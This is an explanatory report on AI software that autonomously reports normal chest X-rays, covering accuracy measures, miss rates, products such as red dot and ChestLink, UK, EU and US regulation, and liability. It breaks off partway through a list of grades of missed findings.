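# Autonomous AI reporting of normal chest X-rays and the findings it misses

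## How software signs off a normal chest X-ray, and the figures used to judge it

In autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, artificial intelligence (AI) software issues the final report without a radiologist or radiographer reading the image first. The software does this only for images it rates as very unlikely to show disease, and a human reads the rest. Hospitals are interested because many cannot report their X-rays on time, and a good part of what they report is normal. The danger is that the software will classify an X-ray as normal when it shows disease, and nobody will look at it.

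A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the heart, lungs, bones and chest cavity. Doctors request it to look for pneumonia, heart failure, lung cancer, scarring of the lungs and other conditions. The patient guide *What Does a Chest X Ray Show?* explains that bone and the heart may hide some signs of disease, and that very small cancers and blood clots in the lungs usually do not show up, so a normal X-ray does not prove that the chest is healthy, whoever reads it. X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a summary of the English trial LungIMPACT. Patients in that trial waited a median of 177 days for their cancer diagnosis when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the cancer, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal.

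In the UK, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) or a specially trained radiographer writes the report, which goes back to the doctor who asked for the X-ray. GPs in England requested 127,000 chest X-rays in September 2025, more than any other test that can help diagnose or rule out cancer, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report.

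The share of chest X-rays that are normal depends on the patients. GPs often request an X-ray to rule something out, and Oxipit, which developed the autonomous product ChestLink, puts the normal share in primary care at up to 80%. The share is higher in screening programmes, where most people have no symptoms. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, cite studies in which 80% to 99% of X-rays were normal. Hospital patients are sicker, and many have X-rays to monitor a known disease. Dyer, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays*, found normal shares from 15% to 75% across nine English hospital sites, in a sample they chose for variety.

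### From image to report

Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, describe the procedure in a working service. They followed red dot, a Behold.ai product, through six weeks of use on GP patients in two NHS trusts. All five researchers worked for Behold.ai or held its shares, so their results need care, but this hardly affects their description of the procedure.

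First the hospital sends the software a digital copy of the image. Red dot uses only this image, while a human reader can also consider the patient's symptoms, smoking history and earlier X-rays. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, tested another product that uses only the image, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, on patients of two Dutch hospitals. The Lunit software also ignores the side view, which a human reader can use and which was available for 95% of the patients.

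The next step is a scope check, because the software is valid only for the kind of image on which its makers developed and tested it. This is typically an X-ray of a standing adult, taken from the front or back and showing the whole chest. Smith and colleagues included only patients aged 18 and over and excluded side views and combined images of chest and abdomen. Schalekamp and colleagues removed 297 bedside images, 102 images of children and 11 that cut off part of the chest, which they identified partly from the labels in the image file and partly by eye. A live service needs to automate this check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), from the AIX-COVNET Collaboration, presents tools for this that the group developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. A weak check leads to missed findings. Of the 36 X-rays that red dot wrongly passed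 in the two trusts, nine were poor images, with the patient rotated or the top or bottom corners of the lungs missing.

The software then scores the image for abnormality. Red dot runs several neural networks (programs that learn patterns from labelled examples) and averages their outputs into one number from 0 (normal) to 1 (abnormal). Lunit's product gives ten scores from 0 to 100, one for each finding it covers, such as a nodule or fluid around the lung. It has no score for "normal", so Schalekamp and colleagues built one by subtracting the highest of the ten from 100. If the highest score was 7, for a nodule, the normality score would be 93. One high score is therefore enough to stop a sign-off under this rule, whereas with averaging, a high output from one network may be offset by low outputs from the others.

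Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold that the hospital and the vendor set in advance, usually after a trial run on the hospital's own X-rays. If the score is below the threshold, the software classes the X-ray as a high-confidence normal and writes a normal report, and the X-ray never joins the radiologists' queue. X-rays that score above the threshold go to a human. In the two trusts, results came back after 7.1 seconds on average.

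As a safeguard, the two trusts had a radiologist audit every X-ray that red dot had signed off, on average 3 hours and 50 minutes after the hospital submitted it, and the trust received the result. The report was autonomous in the sense that it went out before the radiologist looked at the X-ray. Without such an audit, the normal report is final unless the requesting doctor has doubts. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which that doctor can ask for a radiologist's opinion.

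The software is designed never to report disease by itself, and Oxipit's rule for ChestLink is that the slightest suspicion sends the X-ray to a radiologist. A false alarm then does little harm, since a human would have read the image anyway. However, Nash and colleagues point out that a reader who knows the AI has held an image back may be more inclined to see something in it, and may order tests the patient does not need.

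### Software that leaves the report to a human

Most AI products for chest X-rays do something else, and the difference lies in who issues the final report.

Some programs mark suspicious areas on the image. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes one, newly cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that detects and locates lung nodules, air around the lung and other abnormalities. According to the clearance record for the program qXR-Detect, which Innolitics republishes, users must not take its output as the primary interpretation.

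Other systems reorder the worklist so that a radiologist reads the likely abnormal X-rays first, but the radiologist still reads every X-ray. LungIMPACT tested this approach across five NHS trusts. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that it did not speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritisation and 46 without.

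A newer group of tools writes preliminary reports. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers one of them, Aidoc's First Read. The draft may look just like an autonomous report, including the word "normal", but it has no official status until a radiologist accepts it.

With all of these, a person still reads the X-ray, so most of the work remains. NICE advises the NHS on new technology, and its *Recommendations* on such software warn that the software may not reduce the time staff spend on chest X-rays and may even increase it. Only autonomous reporting removes the human reading, which creates both its savings and its particular risk.

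Others use the word "autonomous" more loosely than this report does. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's billing codes, sorts medical AI into three classes. Assistive software supplies data that a doctor must interpret. Augmentative software adds a derived measure, such as a risk score, without drawing a conclusion. Autonomous software generates an interpretation with no doctor involved at that moment. The autonomous class has three levels, and at the lowest a doctor still accepts or rejects the recommendation, so a product can be autonomous for billing and never issue a final report.

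### The measures, on 10,000 invented X-rays

Suppose a department takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which half are abnormal, and switches on a system that signs off a quarter of them.

| | Signed off as normal | Sent to a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Normal | 2,450 | 2,550 | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the system sends to a human, here 4,950 of 5,000, or 99%. Specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it signs off, here 2,450 of 5,000, or 49%. The negative predictive value is the share of signed-off X-rays that are normal, here 2,450 of 2,500, or 98%. The sign-off share is the share of all X-rays that the system reports as normal by itself, here 2,500 of 10,000, or 25%. A specificity of 49% would be poor in most diagnostic tests. Here it means that radiologists still read about half of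 the normal X-rays, which make up about a third of their remaining pile.

The rows of the table depend on a reference standard, the judgement that a study takes as the truth. Dyer and colleagues had two radiologists read each X-ray independently and a third settle disagreements. The first two agreed 82% of the time on whether an X-ray was normal, so the row an X-ray belongs in is less certain than the table makes it look.

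Published studies sometimes use these terms differently. The abstract of the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues gives a "sensitivity for normal radiographs" of 53%, which is specificity in the terms used here. The sign-off share is the measure most affected. Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial system on 1,529 patients in four Danish hospitals and reported that it could handle 7.8% of all X-rays. That figure counts only the 120 correct sign-offs, and including the ten wrong ones raises it to 8.5%. Vasilev and colleagues list the same study at 28% of X-rays "autonomously sorted" and the Dutch study at 53%, but both figures are specificities. The true sign-off share in the Dutch study was 314 of 1,670 X-rays, or 19%.

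### One system, three miss rates

The invented system misses 50 abnormal X-rays, and its miss rate can be correctly stated in three ways. Its vendor could divide by the 5,000 abnormal X-rays and report 1%, while a critic could divide by the 2,500 X-rays it signed off and report 2%. Dividing by all 10,000 X-rays processed gives 0.5%.

The first rate, 100% minus the sensitivity, is the chance that the system passes an abnormal X-ray as normal. The second is 100% minus the negative predictive value, and a GP can use it to judge how far to trust a normal report. The third has no settled name, though Smith and colleagues call it the discrepancy rate. It is useful for planning because multiplying it by the number of X-rays in a year gives the expected number of misses. It also makes the system look best of the three, because its denominator includes thousands of X-rays on which the system made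 no final decision.

The same sums on real studies give the following.

| | Processed | Abnormal | Signed off | Missed | Per abnormal | Per signed-off | Per processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented department | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Dyer and colleagues | 4,060 | 2,258 | 751 | 28 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 1,529 | 1,100 | 130 | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
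| Schalekamp and colleagues | 1,670 | 1,191 | 314 | 60 | 5.0% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| Smith and colleagues | 4,654 | unknown | 930 | 36 | unknown | 3.9% | 0.8% |

The Dutch rates look alarming because the study counted every departure from normal, including pacemakers and old rib fractures. The radiologists had classed 45 of the 60 misses as clinically irrelevant. The last row has gaps because auditors read only the X-rays that red dot had signed off. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,724 were abnormal, so sensitivity can't be calculated. The same will be true for any service that audits only its normal reports.

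Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the software processed live X-rays but its output had no effect on care. Their headline rate of clinically significant misses was 0.05%, or 31 of the 63,083 X-rays processed. The software called 12,422 of these X-rays normal, and the 31 misses are 0.25% of that group, which is five times the headline rate but still only one in 400.

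### Why high sensitivity is not enough

A program that ignored the image and signed off one X-ray in every hundred at random would have a sensitivity of 99%. In the invented department, it would sign off 100 X-rays, about 50 of them abnormal. It would match the real system on misses per abnormal X-ray and per X-ray processed, but about half of its normal reports would be wrong. Sensitivity measures how rarely the system passes an ill patient, but a doctor reading a normal report needs to know what share of normal reports are wrong, which depends on how many ill and healthy patients were X-rayed.

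The arithmetic is short:

wrong sign-offs ÷ right sign-offs = (abnormal X-rays ÷ normal X-rays) × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

If half the X-rays are abnormal, a system with 99% sensitivity and 49% specificity issues one wrong normal report for every 49 correct ones. In a screening clinic where 10% of X-rays are abnormal, the same system issues one wrong normal report for every 441 correct ones. On a ward where 90% are abnormal, it issues nine for every 49, so about one in six of its normal reports is wrong.

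The Danish study shows the effect in real patients. The software had a sensitivity of 99.1%, but 72% of the patients had abnormal X-rays, and ten of its 130 normal reports were wrong. Radiologists graded only one of those ten X-rays as critically abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues estimate the same effect from the averages of 11 studies, a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. Per 10,000 patients, they expect practically no misses if 0.2% have abnormal X-rays, 99 if 45% do (1.9% of the normal reports), and 187 if 85% do (11.6%). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, and specificity varied widely between the studies, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

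The negative predictive value is unreliable on its own because it can be high in a mostly healthy population even when the software misses many abnormal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues' collection of studies includes an Indian one with about a million X-rays, of which only some 3,000 were abnormal. By their reconstruction of its counts, the software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong. Reporting every X-ray as normal without looking at it would have been wrong about three times in 1,000.

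The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, but they vary somewhat. Dyer and colleagues found that red dot signed off between 23% and 56% of the normal X-rays at eight of their nine sites, and far fewer at the ninth. It signed off 51% of X-rays from patients under 30, but only 3.4% from those in their seventies and almost none from older patients. It made no errors in patients over 70, but it signed off fewer than 30 of their X-rays, too few to exclude a true error rate of around one in ten.

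### Confident errors

The table counts all 50 misses in the invented department equally, but their scores may differ greatly. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, and one abnormal X-ray, with a faint shadow, scores 0.09 while another, with a mass, scores 0.01. If the department lowers the threshold to 0.05, the first goes to a radiologist, but the software still signs off the second as normal. The second is a confident error, meaning an abnormal X-ray that scores well below the threshold. Its score gives no sign of the mistake, because hundreds of healthy chests have the same score.

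Schalekamp and colleagues tested the software at two thresholds. At the vendor's default setting, it called 753 X-rays normal, including 28 with urgent findings. At a much stricter setting, it called 314 normal, including four with urgent findings. Three of the four findings were slight or doubtful, one of them a small nodule that CT had already shown to be a stable lymph node. The fourth was a mass at the root of the left lung, which all three radiologists had classed as urgent and CT confirmed. The software placed this X-ray among the most normal-looking fifth of all the X-rays, perhaps because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest.

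When the software scores an abnormal X-ray as clearly normal, moving the threshold far enough to catch the error would leave the software signing off hardly any X-rays. Rechecking borderline sign-offs would not catch it either, because its score is not close to the threshold.

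## Which products may report alone, and what the law allows

No threshold removes every confident error, so a hospital that lets software sign off X-rays accepts that some patients with disease will get a normal report that nobody has checked. Device rules determine whether a company may sell software for this purpose, while radiation and health service rules determine whether a hospital may report an X-ray without a person reading it. In the UK, a product can currently meet the device rules, but the other rules do not allow a hospital to let it report alone.

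### Two products, each called the first

In April 2020 behold.ai announced a CE mark for red dot. A CE mark shows that a product meets European safety rules and may be sold in Europe. According to the company's announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News (2020), this was believed to be the world's first approval for software that can diagnose a chest X-ray as normal. The certificate, from the British standards body BSI, put red dot in Class IIa and covered the company's quality assurance system and the product's design, development and manufacture. The company's chief medical officer added that hospitals could accept red dot's high-confidence normal results automatically, but the announcement does not mention any right to release reports without a radiologist. By 2022, according to The Verge, behold.ai had acknowledged that UK regulators required a radiologist to evaluate every decision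 the product made.

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, announced a CE mark for ChestLink in March 2022. DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022) repeats the company's claim that ChestLink is the first approved product to perform diagnostics autonomously. The claim rests on ChestLink's intended use, the formal statement of what a device is for. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis by Hardian Health, a consultancy with no ties to Oxipit, quotes that statement. If ChestLink is confident that an X-ray has no "actionable" findings, it generates the report and no radiologist reports the image. Because only "actionable" findings count, ChestLink can pass a chest with harmless abnormalities, such as an old healed fracture, and still be working as intended.

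Both claims can be true. Red dot was, as far as its maker knew, the first product with a CE mark for classifying chest X-rays as normal. ChestLink was the first with a certificate for issuing the final report on that basis. At least three other chest X-ray products already had ChestLink's Class IIb status, but their makers did not claim that they were autonomous.

The class depends on how much harm wrong information from the software could do, not on how accurate the software is. Under rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The regulation did not fully apply until May 2021, so Red dot probably got its certificate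 under the older directive that the regulation replaced. The two products may therefore not have had to meet the same requirements.

Class IIb may not be high enough. Hardian Health had not seen Oxipit's technical file, but guessed that the company had argued that a missed finding could seriously harm a patient but not kill one. In support, the consultancy pointed out that nobody could call a finding critical if the X-ray had been waiting three months for a report, and that emergency patients with a suspected critical finding should have a CT scan anyway. The argument is weaker for lung cancer, which may become incurable during delays as long as those LungIMPACT found after missed cancers. Hardian Health was sure of the classification only if ChestLink was meant for outpatients, but it found no public document specifying the setting.

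### The evidence behind ChestLink's certificate

Oxipit published very little evidence when it announced the certificate. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays over more than a year at several pilot sites, while people checked its reports. The chief executive, Gediminas Peksys, reported a sensitivity of 99%, which he said had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" at those sites.

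If only 20% of the 500,000 X-rays were abnormal, in line with Oxipit's own estimate for primary care, a sensitivity of 99% would mean that ChestLink reported about 1,000 abnormal X-rays as normal. Somebody must have judged every one of them to be clinically irrelevant. Oxipit did not publish who made these judgements, what standard they used, or how many X-rays ChestLink reported as normal.

Later NHS data also give reason for caution. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reports the company's estimate that the product would automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. At 15%, ChestLink would have signed off 75,000 of the 500,000 X-rays. In their silent trial, Storey and colleagues found clinically significant misses in 0.25% of the X-rays that the software called normal. The same rate in 75,000 sign-offs would give nearly 190 misses. This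 is only a rough check because the patients were different, but a count of zero suggests either a much better result than in the NHS trial or a less strict way of counting misses.

Such figures are easy to misread. Hardian Health took the 99% to mean that fewer than one case in 100 would come to harm, but sensitivity alone cannot show that, as the Danish results showed. Oxipit has since written that its software removes normal X-rays from the worklist with "99.9% specificity". As the term is used here, that would mean the software signs off almost every normal X-ray, or nearly 80% of all X-rays in a primary care service where 80% are normal. This is twice the upper end of the company's own range for workload reduction, so Oxipit presumably meant something else, perhaps the share of its normal reports that are right. A buyer should ask for the counts behind any such percentage.

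### What a CE mark tests, and what stays private

The maker of a Class IIa or IIb device needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. ChestLink's was TÜV Rheinland, which Hardian Health describes as notoriously strict. Its assessors examined Oxipit's clinical evaluation, benefit-risk analysis and measures for reducing risk. Oxipit must update the clinical evaluation every year with data from actual use.

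Outsiders can check little of this. The technical file is confidential, and the full instructions for use were not public when Hardian Health looked for them. Hardian Health also listed other details that a radiologist would want to know but that EU rules do not require a maker to publish: the size of the training data, the characteristics of the patients in the validation study, the statistical uncertainty, and how the company established that a "normal" X-ray really was normal. No peer-reviewed study of ChestLink existed at the time, and independent accuracy results came only after the certificate.

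The missing information matters to a hospital because the certificate does not establish how the software will perform on that hospital's patients and X-ray machines. Oxipit's deployment plan therefore starts with a test on the hospital's past X-rays, followed by a period in which Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check each report. Only then does the plan allow autonomous reports. Hospitals can also make disclosure a condition of purchase. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) proposes that vendors give every hospital a summary of the training data and its limitations. It also proposes that the UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), publish how much confidence it has in the data.

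Oxipit expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023, and it now has customers outside the UK. It has described ChestLink as the only product with a CE mark for autonomous reporting of high-confidence normal chest X-rays. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit on 15 April 2026. NICE has removed Red dot from its guidance because the product has left the UK market.

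### Why a UK hospital may not leave an X-ray unread

In Great Britain the obstacle is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 (IR(ME)R), which mainly protect patients from unnecessary radiation but also cover what happens to the image. The hospital or other employer must ensure that somebody records a "clinical evaluation" of every patient's X-ray. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since October 2024, define this as interpreting the information from an exposure, including its outcome and implications. This is the task of an operator, a person with the necessary training whom the employer has authorised to do it. Software counts as equipment, and the 2024 amendment extended that category to software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation".

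The ban on autonomous reporting follows from these roles, since an operator does the evaluation and software can only assist. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* states that a hospital may use software to support clinical evaluation but that the software "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could give a definitive ruling. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* also advises developers that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation. The Care Quality Commission enforces the regulations in England, and Scotland and Wales have their own inspectorates. Northern Ireland has separate regulations and had not adopted the 2024 changes by August 2026.

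In 2022 Hardian Health raised the possibility that ChestLink itself might count as an operator or practitioner under these rules and have to register with a professional body. That now looks very unlikely. According to *AI in healthcare* by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales.

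The professional bodies take the same view as the government. In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". The College does not make the law, and a change in the regulations would remove its legal objection but not its objection about the evidence. It wants stronger evidence for more autonomous software, and it accepts that autonomous AI could play a greater role in time. NICE's guidance, which covers only GP patients with suspected lung cancer, requires a clinician to review the X-ray alongside the software.

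Red dot's earlier use in the NHS is hard to reconcile with these rules. In the two trusts that Smith and colleagues studied, normal reports went out before a radiologist checked them. The trusts could argue that this later check was the clinical evaluation and that red dot supplied only a provisional result. This would also fit the condition that behold.ai described to The Verge. But a GP could have acted on the report before the check took place. The study also predates the government's explicit wording of September 2024, so it is a poor precedent for a hospital today. A service that has a radiologist check every sign-off delivers results faster but doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading.

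### Would a signature be enough?

Oxipit disputes that the law is a real barrier. After a debate at UKIO, a British imaging conference, its then chief executive, Peter Corscadden, accepted that IR(ME)R does not currently permit autonomous reporting "unless certain conditions are met". In his view, the concerns fade if a radiologist can sign the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality assurance. He suggested that the barrier might be a misunderstanding and pointed to a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 33% of UK radiology departments auto-reported certain studies or did not report them at all.

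If a radiologist looks at the X-ray before signing the report, a human has made the evaluation and the law is satisfied, but the report is no longer autonomous and much of the saving is lost. If they sign without looking, the hospital keeps the saving, but the radiologist has signed for an X-ray they did not evaluate. According to *IR(ME)R* (2026), guidance that the Royal College of Radiologists wrote with radiographers, physicists and the UK Health Security Agency, a signature shows that the person takes responsibility for that specific task. They may delegate the work to a competent individual, but they remain legally responsible, and someone must oversee, review or check the work. The College's *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) are stricter. They say that a named human author should review, verify and approve everything that AI contributes to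 a report, and that nobody should use an AI-generated format to imply scrutiny that has not taken place. A radiologist who signed a batch of unread reports would breach both sets of guidance.

Corscadden's comparison with unreported X-rays is stronger, because a patient whose X-ray gets no specialist report might be safer with a good program than without one. But a person is still supposed to read these X-rays. When a department leaves an image to the referring doctor, that doctor should interpret it and write the result in the patient's notes to comply with IR(ME)R. If many doctors fail to do so, that is a reason to change the rules or provide more staff, but it does not make it lawful to sign off an X-ray that nobody has read.

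### The European Union

ChestLink's CE mark covers 32 European countries, but there too it settles only whether the product can be sold. IR(ME)R derives from EU directive 2013/59/Euratom on radiation safety, so hospitals in the EU face a similar question. The directive makes a practitioner responsible for each medical exposure, including the clinical evaluation of the outcome. Hardian Health concluded that this responsibility lies with a trained human in both the EU and the UK.

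EU law may be more permissive than this suggests. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, and a radiologist might be responsible for an evaluation without reading each image, by choosing the threshold, auditing the results and answering for the reports. Oxipit says its customers can sign the reports, add disclaimers for patients or send the reports to a low-priority queue for review, which suggests that practice varies. A hospital should therefore check with its national radiation authority and not rely on the vendor's certificate. Data protection law may add further conditions. By Hardian Health's reading, patients must give explicit consent to an automated decision unless national law allows it, and must have a simple way to ask for a human.

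The EU's AI Act treats AI inside medical devices such as these as high-risk, and will also require makers to design it so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these obligations to 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It is not yet clear whether oversight means a human must see each image or only that someone must monitor the system as a whole.

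One company has already built a product on the second interpretation. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first CE certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as normal with no radiologist reading it. The product is in Class IIb, like ChestLink. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Vara links its approval to a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks daily performance, equipment changes, the cancer detection rate, and the share of women called back for more tests. If these figures move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full human reading.

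Autonomy is easier to defend for Vara's product than for chest X-ray reporting. Breast screening looks for one disease in women without symptoms, and around 97% of the mammograms are normal. A chest X-ray service has to exclude dozens of conditions, often in patients with symptoms. However, according to The Next Web, Vara's main study, which covered more than 460,000 women, tested AI as a support for radiologists and did not test autonomous reporting. The certificate also does not oblige any screening programme to use the product. The company says any rollout is subject to national guidelines in its press release, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026).

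### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have cleared any software that issues chest X-ray reports by itself. Its recent decisions concern tools that help a radiologist. In September 2026 DeepHealth received clearance for a program that detects and locates suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary reports, has the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Aidoc was still developing it in June and planned for it to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026).

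The two European pioneers have made little visible progress in the United States. Red dot obtained an FDA clearance in 2020, but only as a triage tool for a collapsed lung. Oxipit told The Verge in 2022 that it planned to apply for FDA clearance for ChestLink, yet Sectra's announcement four years later mentions only the European certificate. The Verge article describes a CE mark as quicker and easier to get than FDA clearance, which may partly explain the difference between the two markets.

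The FDA does not rule out autonomous AI. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a clinician's interpretation. But IDx-DR looks for only one disease, and "this chest is normal" is a much broader claim to prove.

### Who is liable for a miss

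If ChestLink reports an X-ray with a visible tumour as normal, the patient can sue the maker, the hospital or a doctor, but not the software. No clear rule divides the blame among them. The CE mark covers safety and performance and doesn't settle who is liable. EU device rules only require the maker to have enough financial cover for its potential liability. Hardian Health assumed in 2022 that Oxipit was ready to accept full liability for ChestLink's errors, but Oxipit's announcement does not mention liability.

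The UK has little case law on healthcare AI that fails to perform as expected. The Royal College of Radiologists lists several proposals for the manufacturer to share liability with the hospital trust or the government, or to bear it alone when the software works autonomously. Some College members believe that the clinician will always bear some responsibility. This is another problem with Oxipit's suggestion about signatures, because a radiologist who signed an unread report would take responsibility for an error they had no chance to notice.

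Under IR(ME)R, a hospital can delegate the work of compliance but not the legal responsibility for it. A hospital that breaks the regulations may have a defence if it took all reasonably practicable steps to comply, but it would struggle to show this after using software in the one way that the government's guidance rules out.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has been preparing a legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Until the courts or Parliament settle the question, a hospital's best protection is a contract that specifies who compensates a patient, who investigates a missed finding, and who must act when the software's performance declines.

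### What the UK's National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. According to the minutes of an early meeting, the commission's members saw unclear liability as a significant obstacle to the use of AI. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

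The proposal that matters most for autonomous reporting is staged authorisation, which the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after it had proved safe in real use. Oxipit already takes its customers through similar stages, but under the proposal a regulator would decide when a product could move on. The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's working life, a searchable public record of safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Those powers would include fines, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

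The Commission was less definite about liability and did not decide who should pay for a missed cancer. It proposed that manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators share responsibility for safe use, with contracts that set out the duties of the manufacturer and the hospital, so that frontline staff are not left with all of it. It also asked the health department to bring the relevant organisations together to ensure that patients have redress after poor care.

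None of this is law yet. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate cross-government response. The Commission found that public support for AI depends on human oversight, and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, reported that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them. Software that reports alone will have difficulty meeting that wish. Even if the MHRA adopted staged authorisation, the authorisation would apply to the device. Before a hospital could leave an X-ray unread, IR(ME)R or the government's interpretation of it would probably still have to change.

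## Deciding what counts as normal and what counts as a miss

Staged authorisation and contracts about missed findings both depend on counting the misses, but there is no agreed way to count them. Nash and colleagues found no consensus on what a normal chest X-ray is. They propose that the profession or a regulator define it before hospitals let software report alone, and that manufacturers disclose the definition they used in development and testing. For now, researchers decide for each study which findings count as abnormal and whose judgement counts as correct. In one Finnish study of ChestLink, these choices changed the miss rate more than twentyfold.

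### Completely normal and unremarkable X-rays

Many healthy people have something unusual on their chest X-ray, such as an old rib fracture or mild scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). A radiologist may or may not mention it, and the GP does nothing about it either way. Plesner's group in Denmark made a category for such X-rays in a second study, of 1,961 patients, which the Radiological Society of North America summarises in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). The researchers called an X-ray "completely normal" if it had no abnormal findings, "unremarkable" if it had only findings from a list of harmless ones they had drawn up beforehand, and "remarkable" otherwise.

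In the group's earlier study, nine of the ten abnormal X-rays that the software reported as normal had only unremarkable findings, such as an extra rib at the base of the neck, a thin strip of collapsed lung or slight wear in the spine, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). The tenth showed a faint pneumonia. Counting these nine as normal cuts the share of wrong normal reports from 7.7% to 0.8%, or one in 130.

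The lower figure is the better guide to harm, since nobody would treat an extra rib. But whether a finding is harmless can depend on the patient. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal X-ray may look different in a young person than in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. They add that after an operation, the reader must separate expected changes from those that need urgent action. A small nodule may be harmless if it looked the same five years ago, but software that ignores earlier X-rays cannot make that comparison.

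Software that flags every harmless finding saves little work. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested a product that flagged 112 of 458 normal X-rays as abnormal. They suspect that some of the 112 showed old rib fractures or long-standing nodules that the radiologists had not thought worth following up. In others, the product had flagged nipple shadows.

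Developers therefore build their own definition of normal into the product. The software in the second Danish study detects up to 124 findings, and its developer regards 39 of them as unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. For the study, the developer calculated the abnormality score from only the other 85, so none of the 39 could prevent an X-ray from being signed off as normal. A hospital should ask for this list and have its own radiologists review it before looking at any accuracy figures.

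### Three grades of miss

Missed findings that do matter differ in how much harm they can do. The second Danish study sorted them into three grades by what a radiologist would do about them:

- A clinically insignificant miss is a finding that the radiologist would mention in the report without expecting anyone to act on it.
- A clinically significant miss is one that the radiologist would report and expect the doctor to act on.
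- A critical miss is one for which the radiologist would phone the referring doctor at once, check the patient's file to see whether someone had already dealt with it, or state in the report that the patient needs follow-up imaging.

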